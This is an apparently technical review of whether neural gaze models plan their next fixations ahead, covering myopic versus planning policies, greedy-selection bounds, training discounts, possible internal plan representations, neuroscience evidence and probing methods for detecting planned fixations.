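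The researchers compared the models overall using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores how well a model fits and penalises extra parameters. They count a difference above 4.6 as decisive. When they added a penalty for long eye movements, blurred peripheral vision and a tendency to land short of the target to both models, the planning model scored 139 better. Even with no fitted parameters, it scored 59 better than the full myopic model.

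This is strong evidence that people consider a second look when choosing the first, at least in this task. But the experiment used only four shapes, and participants saw them repeatedly over 400 trials. Some could have learned a good starting point for each shape instead of working it out, although the researchers note that people adopted the strategy after about a minute of practice.

The experiment also can't show whether people chose both locations in advance (open-loop planning) or allowed for what the first look might reveal (closed-loop planning). The first look revealed only whether the target was there, so both kinds of planning led to the same fixations. The six-cell example has the same limitation. On a natural image, each glimpse can reveal much more, and a good second look may depend on what the first one revealed.

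Hoppe and Rothkopf list four other studies that found human gaze inefficient, including Verghese's *Active search for multiple targets is inefficient* (2012) and Morvan and Maloney's *Human visual search does not maximize the post-saccadic probability of identifying targets* (2012). They point out that such studies compared people with an ideal observer that maximises only the benefit of the next look. By that standard, someone who starts at cell 2 makes a mistake of 0.05. They suggest re-examining these results. They also suggest re-examining studies that concluded people are myopic, because those studies may have used images on which both policies look in the same places.

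The suggestion is reasonable, but it can explain a shortfall only when people had another fixation left to make. With a single fixation, the planning and myopic policies are identical, so any shortfall is real.

The same design would work on a gaze model that received the number of remaining fixations as an input. If the model's first fixation never changed with that number, even on images where the best first fixation does, the model would probably be myopic.

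### When greedy looking is good enough

Planning can add only a limited amount when the reward is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Adding a look to a small set of looks then helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Covering an area is a standard example, since a cell revealed by two looks counts only once. If extra looks also never reduce the reward, choosing each look greedily, for its immediate gain, achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best reward possible with the same number of looks.

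This classic result applies when someone picks all the locations in advance. A gaze model sees each glimpse before choosing the next. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the guarantee to such cases. Let $\psi$ stand for the looks taken so far and what they showed, and let $\Delta(\ell\mid\psi)$ be the expected gain from looking at $\ell$ next. The reward is adaptive submodular if

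$$\Delta(\ell\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(\ell\mid\psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains everything in $\psi$ and possibly more. In other words, nothing the model sees can make a location it hasn't visited more valuable than before. If the expected gain is also never negative, the myopic policy earns at least 63% of what the best policy earns, however far ahead that policy plans. A myopic policy with twice as many looks earns at least 86%.

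One of their examples is medical diagnosis, where each test rules out some possible illnesses. The total probability of the illnesses ruled out is adaptive submodular, so choosing tests greedily works well. Classifying an image from glimpses is similar, with classes in place of illnesses. The analogy is loose because a glimpse usually makes a class less likely without excluding it, and the guarantee applies to the probability ruled out, not accuracy. Still, it is a reason to expect planning to help little in ordinary classification.

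The 63% is a minimum, so planning can still help. In the six-cell example, the myopic policy gets 85% of the best possible reward, well above the minimum, and planning adds the other 15 percentage points.

Golovin and Krause describe a second bound that is more useful for designing an experiment, because a researcher could use it to discard images on which planning cannot help. For ordinary submodular rewards with $k$ looks, the best possible reward is at most the greedy reward plus the sum of the $k$ largest gains from single extra looks. After the looks at 3 and 5, an extra look at 2 would add 0.15 and any other would add nothing, so the bound is 0.85 + 0.15 + 0 = 1.00, which equals the true optimum in this example.

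The six-cell reward does not meet the adaptive condition, because after an empty look at 2, the expected gain from looking at 5 rises from 0.48 to 1. The classic guarantee still applies, since the second look matters only if the first one failed, and so every policy is equivalent to a pair of looks chosen in advance.

Clues violate the condition much more severely. Suppose one of eight boxes holds the target, and a sign elsewhere in the image shows which one. Looking at the sign never finds the target, so a myopic policy, which picks each look by its immediate chance of finding the target, opens boxes at random and succeeds with probability 0.25 in two looks. A planning policy looks at the sign, then opens the right box, and always succeeds. With $n$ boxes, the myopic policy's chance falls to $2/n$, so no fixed minimum like 63% can hold. Golovin and Krause use a harder version, in which groups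 of locations jointly encode where a treasure is, to prove that without their condition even approximating the best policy can be computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

Whether a clue calls for planning depends on what the model is rewarded for. If it were rewarded for reducing uncertainty about the target's location, the sign would be worth 3 bits at once and a box only about 0.54 bits, so a myopic policy would read the sign first. Suppose instead that the task is to classify a digit, and the clue is an arrow pointing to it. The arrow contains no information about which digit it is, so looking at it doesn't immediately improve the answer. A policy trained only on immediate improvement therefore gets no reward for looking at the arrow, but a planning policy can benefit because the arrow shows where to look next.

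Planning may help most in tasks with clues, but a planned fixation is hard to detect in them. Before the model reads the arrow, it has no information about where its second look will go, so a probe at lag 2 has no definite location to decode. After it reads the arrow, the digit is its next fixation, at lag 1. Tasks like the six cells offer a smaller gain from planning, but they are better for a first experiment because the second location is settled before the first look.

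### What different training methods reward

Even when a task rewards planning, the training method may not pass that reward on to the network. This depends on the discount, which determines whether a fixation gets credit for later improvements, and on the gradient path, which determines which parts of the network learn from that credit.

| Model | Discount | What learns from the reward for fixations |
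|---|---|---|
| Hassler and colleagues | 0 | A small policy head that reads the memory |
| AdaptiveNN | 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on the task | Policy and value networks that read the memory |
| AdaGlimpse | 0.99 | Separate networks that reread all earlier glimpses |
| Pourrahimi and colleagues | Not given | A small policy network that reads a frozen memory |

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, introduced AdaptiveNN, which glances at a low-resolution version of the image and then picks detailed fixations. The return for fixation $t$ is a discounted sum of improvements:

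$$\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,(r_{t'}-r_{t'-1})$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the negative of the task loss after fixation $t'$, up to a constant factor. The discount is 0.5 for classifying ImageNet photographs, 0.2 for recognising traffic signs and 1.0 for finding requested digits in an image. Wang and colleagues chose 1.0 for the search task because completing the search matters more there than instant results. In the six-cell example, a discount of 0.2 would favour starting at 3, while 0.5 and 1.0 would favour starting at 2. A discount above zero can therefore still be too low to reward planning, though the real tasks will have different thresholds.

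*AdaGlimpse* (Pardyl, Wronka and colleagues, 2024) also rewards each glimpse for the drop in loss it brings, but with a discount of 0.99, so a glimpse gets nearly full credit for later drops too. After an initial period, training alternates by epoch between the image-processing network and the glimpse-choosing networks.

Hassler and colleagues reward the policy only for the immediate drop in loss. They also block the policy's gradient at the memory, so that only the task loss trains the memory, and they report that Wang and colleagues also block this gradient. When Hassler and colleagues let the gradient through, task performance dropped, apparently because the policy's gradient caused rare but very large updates to the rest of the network. Keeping the policy's choice of next fixation from becoming too deterministic restored most of the lost performance.

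None of the four models uses the reward for good fixations to train the network that processes glimpses for the main task. If one of them learned to plan, the networks that choose fixations would be the natural place to look for evidence of it. The memory would contain only what it learned to store for the main task, and the policy would have to compute a plan from that.

Hassler and colleagues note that without the gradient block, the training signals from later fixations also flow back into earlier memory states. With a discount of zero, such a model would still learn to pick each fixation for its immediate benefit, but its memory could learn to store information that makes a later choice better, including the location of a later fixation. It could therefore hold a planned fixation while following a myopic policy.

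Hassler and colleagues tested whether training a fixation policy on a longer return helps. They froze an ImageNet model that had been trained on random fixations, then trained new policy heads to choose its fixations. Some heads learned from the immediate drop in loss after each fixation, and others from the loss after the last glimpse. Training on the final loss is equivalent to using a discount of 1, because the individual drops add up to the total drop, and the loss before a fixation doesn't depend on that fixation.

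| Glimpses | Random fixations | Reward for immediate drop | Reward for final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (as in training) | 63.54% | 65.89% | 65.27% |
| 10 | 65.80% | 66.58% | 64.21% |

Crediting fixations for later improvements did not help on ImageNet, and with ten glimpses the heads trained on the final loss did worse than random fixations. The lack of benefit would make sense if classifying photographs resembles the diagnosis example, where greedy choices do well.

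The test is too small to show that planning is useless there. It used two heads per method, and the two trained on the final loss differed by almost a percentage point at four glimpses. The final loss is also a noisier training signal, since it depends on all the fixations together. A perfect planner should do at least as well as a myopic policy over the four glimpses it trained for, so the small deficit probably reflects the difficulty of training. At ten glimpses, a policy that had learned to plan for four could do badly simply because it was planning for too few. The researchers don't determine the cause.

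### Stored for later, or useful anyway?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two reasons why a network's activations at one step may help it at a later one. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that is no use at the current step but will be useful later, which it learns to do because gradients from later steps flow back to earlier ones during training. With "breadcrumbs", the features that are most useful now also happen to help later.

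They tested this by training language models with those backward gradients cut, so that no step could learn to prepare for a later one. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on an artificial task designed to require preparation. On ordinary text, the results suggested breadcrumbs more than pre-caching, though pre-caching increased with model size.

The same distinction applies to gaze, although a probe could read either kind of information. If a model keeps a record of a curved stroke at upper left because it helps identify the digit, that record is a breadcrumb, even if the model later looks there. A location is pre-cached if it does nothing for the current answer and the model stores it only for choosing a later fixation.

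In the standard model of Hassler and colleagues, gradients from the task loss flow back from later glimpses, so the memory can learn to store image content for later answers. But no gradient trains it to store a location so that it can choose a later fixation well. If a probe decoded lag-2 fixations from that memory, they would be breadcrumbs with respect to gaze.

A version of Wu, Morris and Levine's test could separate the two in other models. It would train two copies of a gaze model on images like the six cells, with a discount factor high enough to reward planning. In both copies, the reward for a fixation would train the memory state that the policy read when choosing it. In the second copy, it would also train the earlier memory states. If a probe predicted lag-2 fixations equally well from both copies, breadcrumbs would be enough to explain its success. If it predicted them clearly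 better from the second copy, that copy had probably learned to store information for later fixations.

Such a comparison looks feasible. Hassler and colleagues compared models on ImageNet using a single shortened run of each. A model whose memory received the policy gradient reached 61.9% accuracy when they kept its policy from becoming too certain, while a model with the gradient blocked reached 61.6%. Both runs used a discount of zero, so they show only that a memory can learn from the reward for fixations without losing accuracy.

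## What would a planned fixation look like inside the network?

A probe can detect a plan only if it targets roughly the form in which the network stores it. In Sokoban, probes for individual squares found the plan, while probes for timed actions found very little. So before probing a gaze model, a researcher needs some idea of the forms a planned fixation could take. The table lists four candidates, including the possibility that the network stores no plan.

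| Candidate | In memory before the first of two looks | After the first look |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | Separate directions hold the next location and the one after it | The second entry takes first place, or a marker moves on to it |
| Labelled map | Each location carries the number of looks until the model visits it | Every label counts down by one |
| Priority map | Each location has a score for how worthwhile it is to look there now | The visited location's score drops, and the second-highest peak becomes the highest |
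| No stored plan | Only what the model has seen, and where | The model works out the next look from its updated memory |

A real network could mix these forms, and the priority map is the hardest to tell apart from a plan.

### An ordered list

The clearest examples of ordered lists come from neuroscience. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes a task in which monkeys saw three of six targets, arranged in a hexagon, one after another and, after a delay, had to make saccades (rapid eye movements) to them in the same order. During the delay, activity in the prefrontal cortex split into three nearly orthogonal subspaces, one for each place in the order. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of possible activity patterns. If two subspaces are orthogonal, activity in one can change without changing activity in the other.

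In a gaze network, an ordered list would look something like this:

$$h_t \approx B_1\,\ell_{t+1}+B_2\,\ell_{t+2}+B_3\,\ell_{t+3}+\text{everything else}$$

The columns of the matrix $B_k$ are the directions that encode the location at lag $k$. A separate linear probe for each lag would suit this encoding well.

Such a list can be organised in two ways. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes subspaces for the present, the immediate future and the more distant future, all active at once. In a gaze network built like this, the contents have to move after every fixation, so the location that $B_2$ holds at time $t$ must be in $B_1$ at time $t+1$. A researcher could check this by comparing the lag-2 probe's output before a fixation with the lag-1 probe's output after it.

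In the hexagon task, each subspace instead held the location for a fixed rank in the sequence (first, second or third). The contents could then stay in place while something else tracked progress through the sequence. A lag-2 probe trained on all time steps together would do badly on such a network, because the location it is meant to decode is in a different subspace at each step. Training a separate probe for each time step would avoid this problem.

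The monkeys were shown the order and had to remember it, so these results don't show whether a network trained to classify images would learn to build a list of its own. Some evidence suggests that people plan several looks ahead when they choose their own path. *Saccades toward the target are planned as sequences* (*Psychological Science*, 2014) reports two experiments on visual search. In the first, the display could change during the initial saccade, and people's ability to depart from their planned path depended on how quickly they could process the new display. The second measured how planned paths affected another task, and showed that the paths could include at least three destinations. These results are behavioural, so they don't show which form the plan takes in the brain.

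### A map with labels

The path channels in Sokoban mostly don't need to encode timing, because each arrow leads to a neighbouring square and following the arrows recovers the order. But gaze can jump anywhere in the image, so a map that only marked the locations to visit would not show their order. Each location would also need a label for when the model will look there, or a pointer to the next location.

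For this form, the best probe would read one location's features at a time and predict the number of fixations until the model visits that location. This only works if the memory has a spatial layout, which the 2014 model's memory lacks.

### The priority map

A priority map scores every location by how worthwhile it is to look there now. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, write the priority of an item $i$ as a weighted sum:

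$$F(i)=w_S S(i)+w_G G(i)+w_H H(i)$$

Here $S$ measures how much the item stands out, $G$ how well it matches the target, and $H$ the influence of earlier target locations. The weights on $S$, $G$ and $H$, fitted to 114,232 first fixations by people searching for a known target, were −0.05, 1.34 and 2.09. How much an item stood out therefore had almost no effect in these tasks. The model fits human choices well, but it covers only the first fixation of each search, so it doesn't test how a map produces a sequence.

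A model can turn a map into a sequence of fixations by repeatedly looking at the highest peak and then lowering it. This lowering is called inhibition of return. *Finding any Waldo with zero-shot invariant and efficient visual search* describes a model that generates a whole sequence of fixations from one attention map of the image, and it found its targets in 2.8 fixations on average. The model in *Look twice* adds four maps together and fixates the maximum. Two of the maps stay fixed, while the other two, which depend on the latest saccade and on memory, change after every look. Neither model has to choose its second location before making its first look, but anyone who could read the maps could often predict both.

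Suppose a map gives locations A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the next fixation, and the model never revisits a location. If the model always picks the most probable location, its second fixation is always at B. If it samples from these probabilities, its second fixation is at B 37% of the time. A probe that always predicted B would beat the 25% chance level at lag 2 in both cases, even though the model has not planned its second fixation.

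The six-cell task from the previous section has the same problem, even though planning helps there. A planning policy could score each first look by the total reward it leads to. With a discount of 0.9, looks at cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 score 0.952, 0.822, 0.830 and 0.948. Cells 2 and 5 score highest, and they are also the planned sequence. But cell 5 scores highly because it would be a good *first* look, with cell 2 to follow, not because it comes second in the plan.

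This will happen whenever the total reward depends only on which two locations the model visits, because both locations in the best pair are then equally good places to start, apart from discounting. To avoid this, an experiment would need a second location that is a poor first choice, such as one where an item appears only after the first glimpse.

The second peak of a lasting priority map nearly meets the definition of a planned fixation. The map represents the location now, and this may influence where the model looks later. But the map doesn't commit the model to looking there second. It represents the location only as a good place to look now, and the location's place in the order depends on how the other locations score. Forcing the first look to D would help distinguish a list from a priority map, since a list would still lead to B next, while a priority map would lead to A.

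### When graded activity encodes an order

Research on movement complicates this distinction, because brains seem to encode order in graded activity. In *Parallel processing of serial movements in prefrontal cortex*, Averbeck, Chafee and colleagues (2002) recorded small groups of neurons while monkeys copied geometrical shapes. Each segment of a shape had its own pattern of activity. Just before the monkey began drawing, the relative strengths of these patterns matched the order in which it would draw the segments.

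This is what a theory called competitive queuing predicts. Kornysheva, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Competitive Queuing of Ordinal Structure Underlies Skilled Sequential Action*, describe how it works:

1. A planning layer activates every item in the sequence at once, the first most strongly and later ones progressively less.
2. The items compete in a second layer, where the strongest suppresses the others.
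3. The winning item produces its action, then inhibits itself in the planning layer.
4. The next strongest item wins, and the cycle repeats.

They tested the theory on people who had learned to make sequences of five finger presses from memory. They trained a classifier to recognize the pattern of brain activity just before each press, then applied it to the period before the signal to start. In the last second of preparation, the first press had the highest probability, followed by the second, third and fourth. The fourth and fifth did not differ significantly. Muscle recordings showed only the first press, so the ranking did not come from fingers already tensing in order.

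Steps 2 to 4 are almost the same as a priority map with inhibition of return. But in competitive queuing, a separate signal for position in the sequence sets each item's strength, whereas on a priority map, a location's strength depends on how worthwhile it is to look there. A researcher who found graded activity for several future fixations in a gaze model would need to vary value and order separately to know which one the activity reflected.

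Histed and Miller (2006), in *Microstimulation of Frontal Cortex Can Reorder a Remembered Spatial Sequence*, electrically stimulated the supplementary eye field while monkeys held two locations in memory. This affected the order in which the monkeys looked at the locations, but not their memory of which locations they had seen. Histed and Miller conclude that the brain can hold order separately from the items. But competitive queuing might produce the same result, because slightly changing one of two similar strengths could reverse the order while keeping both items in memory.

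A trained gaze network may not fit either account exactly. Kornysheva and colleagues note that recurrent networks trained to reproduce sequences tend to mix item and position, whereas competitive queuing keeps them separate.

### Computing each look afresh

A model with no stored plan can still have a predictable scanpath. An older theory of movement, associative chaining, holds that each action in a sequence triggers the next. A gaze model could similarly learn to look at a face's right eye after looking at the left one, at least most of the time. Before the first look, the model's memory would contain nothing specifically about the second. But a probe could still guess the second look by predicting the first and using the fact that one usually follows the other.

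One way to check for this is to compare cases where the model's state before the first look is the same but the random draw sends that look to different places. The second look should depend on where the first one landed if the model is chaining, but stay roughly the same if it is following an ordered list. The test is imperfect because a planning model could also revise its plan after an unexpected glimpse.

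### Where is the target, relative to what?

A stored location needs a coordinate system. Image-centred coordinates give its position in the picture, which stays the same wherever the model looks. Gaze-centred coordinates give its direction and distance from the current fixation, so they become incorrect whenever the fixation moves.

Suppose a model is looking at (10, 10) and plans to look at (30, 10) and then (30, 40). In gaze-centred coordinates, its targets are (20, 0) and (20, 30). After the first look, the second target is straight ahead along one axis, at (0, 30). If the model still used (20, 30), it would end up looking at (50, 40). To avoid this, it has to subtract the movement it has just made:

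$$\ell_{t+2}-\ell_{t+1}=(\ell_{t+2}-\ell_t)-(\ell_{t+1}-\ell_t)$$

Primates face this problem too, because their eye-movement system uses gaze-centred coordinates, as *The Limits of Predictive Remapping of Attention Across Eye Movements* explains. *Perisaccadic Updating of Visual Representations and Attentional States* reviews experiments in which monkeys made two saccades in a row. Between the two saccades, neurons in the superior colliculus, a brain area that helps control eye movements, signalled the correct vector for the second, so the brain had already updated the target. Disrupting or damaging the parietal cortex made humans and monkeys worse at such tasks.

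Some neurons begin to adjust to an eye movement, or saccade, before it happens. Duhamel and colleagues described this adjustment, called remapping, in the lateral intraparietal area in 1992. *The functional roles of neural remapping in cortex* uses one of their neurons as an example. The neuron normally responds to a stimulus in one part of the visual field, its response field. To test for remapping, researchers show a stimulus outside that field, at the place the field will cover after the saccade. Remapping before the saccade requires information about the coming movement, which *Conjunctive tuning and cortical geometry shape predictive visual remapping* traces to a copy of the movement command.

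Remapping alone is not evidence that the network has planned two fixations. It requires information about only the next movement (lag 1), and a gaze-centred priority map would need remapping just as a list of targets would.

If the memory linearly encodes both the target's position relative to the gaze and the current fixation, a linear probe can add them to recover the target's position in the image. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network stores the target's position in image coordinates. A better test is whether the stored values change when the gaze moves but the target stays in place.

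### What researchers have found in gaze models

Pourrahimi and colleagues looked for both kinds of coordinates in the memory of their search model. They decoded similarity to the target on a 10-by-10 grid fixed to the image and a 3-by-3 grid centred on the gaze. The image-centred map stayed in the same subspace over time, so a decoder trained at one step also worked at others. The gaze-centred map moved to a different subspace, especially between the first and second steps. This change was close to a rotation, because rotating the decoder from one step produced a decoder that worked well at another.

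In a planning experiment, a probe can fail on later steps even when the information is still there. Nearby locations also had similar directions in memory, so an edit aimed at one location may affect its neighbours.

These decoders did not decode future fixations. The "prospective fixation signals" in *Emergent brain-like representations in a goal-directed neural network model of visual search* could be either entries in a list of planned fixations or peaks on a priority map.

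Pourrahimi and colleagues also found that the probability of looking at a location rises until the model looks there, then falls suddenly, but not to zero. Either a plan or a priority map could produce this pattern. In the example with four locations, the probability of B rises from 0.30 to 0.60 after a look at A, because A is no longer competing with it.

Hassler and colleagues found a similar rise before fixation in the scores their policy gives to locations in natural images. A location's score dropped sharply after the model fixated it, then partly recovered. This policy learned from a myopic reward, so a rise before fixation can't be used as a sign of planning. Part of the rise may also come from how the data were selected, because the average covers only locations the model eventually fixated, and the model tends to fixate a location when its score is high.

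Of the models discussed here, theirs has a memory that looks especially suitable for a labelled map. The memory is a 64-by-64 grid in image coordinates, with 128 features per cell. The policy head, a small convolutional network, reads this grid and gives each cell a single score for the next fixation.

But the way the memory updates makes a Sokoban-style plan unlikely. Each cell updates using only its own previous state and the new glimpse features at that position, and the encoder that produces those features does not receive the memory. So what the model has stored about one location can't directly change what it stores about another. The Sokoban network, by contrast, extends its plan by passing information between neighbouring squares at every tick.

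The policy head can compare locations, but the model does not carry the head's activations over to the next step. If the head used a predicted second fixation to choose the first, it would have to compute the second again at the next step. The chess network shows that look-ahead within a single pass is possible. A researcher should therefore probe the policy head as well as the memory, because a negative result from the memory alone would not rule out planning.

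In the 2014 model, one vector is used for both the gaze and the answer, so it would be hard to tell which of the two a decoded location is for. The two-layer design of Pan and colleagues narrows the search for a planned fixation to the lower layer, since only that layer can affect gaze. *EVA* (2026) uses the same division.

Both layers in Pan and colleagues' model are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that carries two vectors from one step to the next, the hidden state and the cell state. A planned fixation could be encoded in either, so a probe should cover both. The model often looks at the same part of an object several times before making a longer jump, so simply predicting that it will stay near its current location may work well at lag 2. A probe's success would mean little unless it beat this baseline.

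During training, the model estimates its expected reward from both layers together, which also seems relevant to planning. Using both layers instead of one raised accuracy from 99.01% to 99.26% with ten glimpses on handwritten digits. But the estimate only helps train the policy. The model doesn't use it to compare possible glimpses when choosing where to look.

### Predicting what a look will reveal

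To compare sequences of glimpses, a network needs to predict what each glimpse would reveal. The planning policy in the previous section depends on $h_{t+1}$, the memory state after the next glimpse, but the network has to choose where to look before that state exists. A forward model, which predicts the result of a possible action, can estimate $h_{t+1}$ for each candidate glimpse.

*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* introduces glimpse prediction networks, which learn something close to this. Each network receives the features of the current glimpse and predicts those of the next one. Some versions also receive the vector of the coming saccade. When one network received a glimpse of an elephant's face and a saccade down and to the right, its prediction best matched a glimpse of the same elephant's trunk and feet.

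All versions learned which things tend to occur in the same scene. Only the versions given the saccade vector made predictions that were closer to the next glimpse than to other glimpses from that scene, once the researchers had accounted for the similarity already present in the input. The versions with a recurrent memory also made better predictions after more glimpses of a scene.

The recurrent version with saccade vectors received each movement relative to its current gaze. Tests on artificial scenes showed that it had learned to add up these movements and link each glimpse to an absolute location in the image. A planner would benefit from this image-centred memory because it could return to a stored location without updating every target after each look.

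DeepGaze III, the model of human gaze mentioned earlier, supplies these networks' scanpaths, so they do not choose where to look. To use one for planning, a researcher would have to give it a possible saccade, treat the predicted glimpse as real, and then have it predict the glimpse after a second saccade. Repeating this for several sequences of saccades would show which one seemed best, although errors in the first prediction would carry over into the second.

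Predicting only one set of features is also a problem. In the earlier example, a sign shows which of eight boxes contains the target. A single prediction of the sign might blend all eight possible readings, or pick one and be wrong most of the time. A planner needs to represent that each reading is possible and that any of them would determine where to look next.

A gaze network might learn to make such predictions without a separate forward model. To look for them, a researcher could train a probe to predict what the second glimpse will contain before the network makes its first look. The probe would have to do better than one that uses only the blurred surroundings already visible to the network.

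## What can serve as ground truth when the plan is unknown?

Training a probe requires a correct label for every example. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues could use the agent's later moves as labels, because nothing unexpected happened between planning a move and making it. With a glimpse policy, new information or a random draw can change where the model looks after it has planned a fixation. If a probe fails to predict the second fixation, the probe may be wrong, or the model may have planned to look at the predicted location and then looked elsewhere.

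### How well could any probe do?

Suppose a model in a given memory state looks left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. A probe can do no better than to answer "left" every time, so its accuracy cannot exceed 70%. If $c$ stands for one cell of a grid over the image, the highest accuracy that any probe on $h_t$ can reach at lag 2 is

$$A_{\max}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_c\ \Pr(\ell_{t+2}=c\mid h_t)\Bigr]$$

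A score of 65% is mediocre if this ceiling is 100% and nearly perfect if it is 70%.

In the 2014 model, which draws each fixation from a Gaussian, the ceiling takes the form of an error that no probe can avoid. For each coordinate it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell_{t+2}\mid h_t)=\sigma^2+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mu(h_{t+1})\mid h_t\bigr)$$

where $\mu(h_{t+1})$ is the centre that the policy outputs and $\sigma$ is the fixed spread around it. The $\sigma^2$ comes from the second draw, and a researcher can remove it by using the centre as the label instead of the drawn location. The rest comes from where the first draw lands and what the model sees there, so it remains.

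To estimate the ceiling, a researcher can save the memory state, run the rest of the episode many times on the same image, and count where the second fixation lands. This gives the ceiling for a predictor given both the image and $h_t$. A probe given only $h_t$ has a lower ceiling, because it has no access to the unseen parts of the image. Small samples also inflate the estimate. If a model is equally likely to look at two places, the more common one will account for 62% of ten runs on average, rather than 50%. Choosing the most common location from half of the runs and scoring it on the other half avoids this.

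Another option is to remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable location, as Hassler and colleagues do when they evaluate their models. They describe the trained policies as highly peaked, so this probably changes few fixations. The model then follows the same scanpath, including the same second fixation, every time it sees the same image, but a model without a plan would be just as repeatable.

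### The model's own later fixations

The easiest label to obtain is the scanpath that the model actually follows. *Chameleon* (2026) uses the robotic equivalent, training a decoder to read from a robot policy's working state which cup or plate the robot would act on later. It reports that, in the two cases marked, the decoder reached a set accuracy 10 and 17 time steps earlier than it did on a version of the policy without one training component. However, the policy was itself trained to predict the same future labels. The decoder's success therefore shows that the training worked, but is weak evidence about whether a policy would start to plan without it.

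Even a system known to plan may not do what it planned. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a robot planner for scenes in which some objects hide others. The planner searches two actions ahead using a learned model of the scene, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and then builds a new search tree. The new search may select a different second action from the one originally planned. Anyone studying this planner could read the planned second action from its search tree, but a trained gaze network has no such tree.

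The researcher also has to decide how far ahead the probe should predict. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that in earlier work on predicting future words, the probe's designer fixed this distance in advance. The Sokoban labels don't require a fixed distance, because they describe the next time something happens at a square, however far off that is. The equivalent label for gaze would be whether the model will fixate a given cell at any of its remaining looks.

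A fuller label is the distribution of second fixations over, say, 100 resampled continuations, and the researcher trains the probe to match it. If a model has a plan but sometimes departs from it, the planned location should still receive most of the weight. The extra runs are practical for small models. Resampling accounts for chance variation, but it can't distinguish planning from consistent reacting. The distribution will be just as sharp for a model that reacts the same way every time, such as one that looks at a face's right eye whenever it has just looked at the left.

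### Blanking the glimpse in between

One way to separate them is to let the model make its first fixation but withhold what it would have seen there. If it still moves to its usual second location, the content of the first glimpse did not cause that move.

Skipping the memory update would be the obvious way to do this, but it fails in the 2014 model. The policy there reads only $h_t$, so an unchanged $h_t$ produces the same centre again, and the model looks at roughly the same place twice. The memory has to register that a look has taken place. A better version of the test would run as follows:

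1. Run the model normally up to $h_t$ and let it choose $\ell_{t+1}$.
2. Feed in the true coordinates of $\ell_{t+1}$ with an uninformative patch, such as a black square, an average patch, or a blurred one that shows no more than earlier glimpses did.
3. Update the memory and record the centre of the next fixation.
4. Repeat with the other patches, and keep the location as a label only if they agree.

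Step 4 matters because a blank can be informative. On an image of a white digit on a black background, a black patch means there is no stroke there. In the six-cell example, the second look is for cases where the first finds nothing. A blank can also push the memory into a state it never reached in training. This risk is larger in Hassler and colleagues' model, because each glimpse covers the whole image at falling resolution, so a black glimpse removes the entire view. The blurred patch is probably the safest choice for that model.

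The test can miss a real plan. If a model has stored "look at the upper box if the sign is red and the lower box if it is blue", blanking the sign removes the information it needs to choose. The test can also produce false positives, because the second peak of a priority map survives the blank, and so does a habit that depends only on coordinates, such as always moving right after a look at the left edge. Still, the test provides a label that excludes reactions to new content. This looks like the best label available for a first experiment, used alongside the ordinary scanpath. The share of images on which the two agree would show how much the second look depends on what the first one reveals.

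### Optimal sequences and human ones

Instead of asking what the model does, a researcher could work out what it ought to do. Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019), in *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training*, computed sequences of this kind for photographs of faces and birds. Given the glimpses so far, their method draws $N$ complete images $I^{(n)}$ that roughly match them from a bank of 1.5 million generated pictures. For each candidate location, it cuts the corresponding glimpse out of every drawn image and measures how uncertain a classifier would still be about the class $y$. It then picks the location with the lowest average:

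$$\ell_t=\arg\min_{\ell}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\bigl[q(y\mid \text{glimpses of } I^{(n)} \text{ at } \ell_{1:t-1},\ell)\bigr]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $q$ is the classifier's output. The sum includes only the uncertainty left after the current look, so the sequence is greedy, and a myopic policy could reproduce it exactly. "Near-optimal" refers to each look on its own. A probe that predicted these locations at lag 2 would therefore provide no evidence of planning. Harvey and colleagues built the sequences to speed up the training of gaze models, but a network trained to imitate them would make a good myopic control.

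Optimal sequences of several looks are available only for small problems. *Optimal control of eye-movements during visual search* (2017) treats search as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an observer keeps a belief about where the target is and a policy uses that belief to choose the next fixation. In *Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search*, Chen and Perona (2014) solved a related problem, the best trade-off between speed and accuracy, by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final decision. They report that the calculation becomes very demanding when a scene contains many items. A 64-by-64 grid already has about 16.8 million ordered pairs of looks, before counting what the first look might reveal.

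Even an exact optimum would describe an ideal observer, not the network under study. Several sequences are often about equally good, like looking at cells 2 and 5 in either order in the six-cell example. Hassler and colleagues trained models on the same task from different random starting points and gave them identical fixation histories. The models' preferred next locations were still at least 20% of the image width apart on average. Computed optima are therefore useful for choosing images where planning helps, but the probe's labels should come from the model itself.

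Human scanpaths are even further removed from a network's plan, because they record only what people did. Agreement between human and model scanpaths can also mislead, because people tend to look at the centre of a picture and a model may too. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) treats this shared tendency as a confound. The models of Hassler and colleagues make more horizontal and vertical movements than diagonal ones, as people do. But they make longer jumps than people, and they do not tend to follow a long movement with short ones that explore a region.

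### Why decoding proves little by itself

Suppose the labels are good and a linear probe predicts the second fixation well from $h_t$. The past glimpses $g_{1:t}$ and fixations $\ell_{1:t}$ determine $h_t$, so

$$I(\ell_{t+2};\,h_t\mid g_{1:t},\ell_{1:t})=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved the same about language models. The internal states of BERT, a well-known model, contain no more information about a word's grammatical role than the sentence itself does. They concluded that, in a certain sense, probing may not be a well-grounded enterprise at all.

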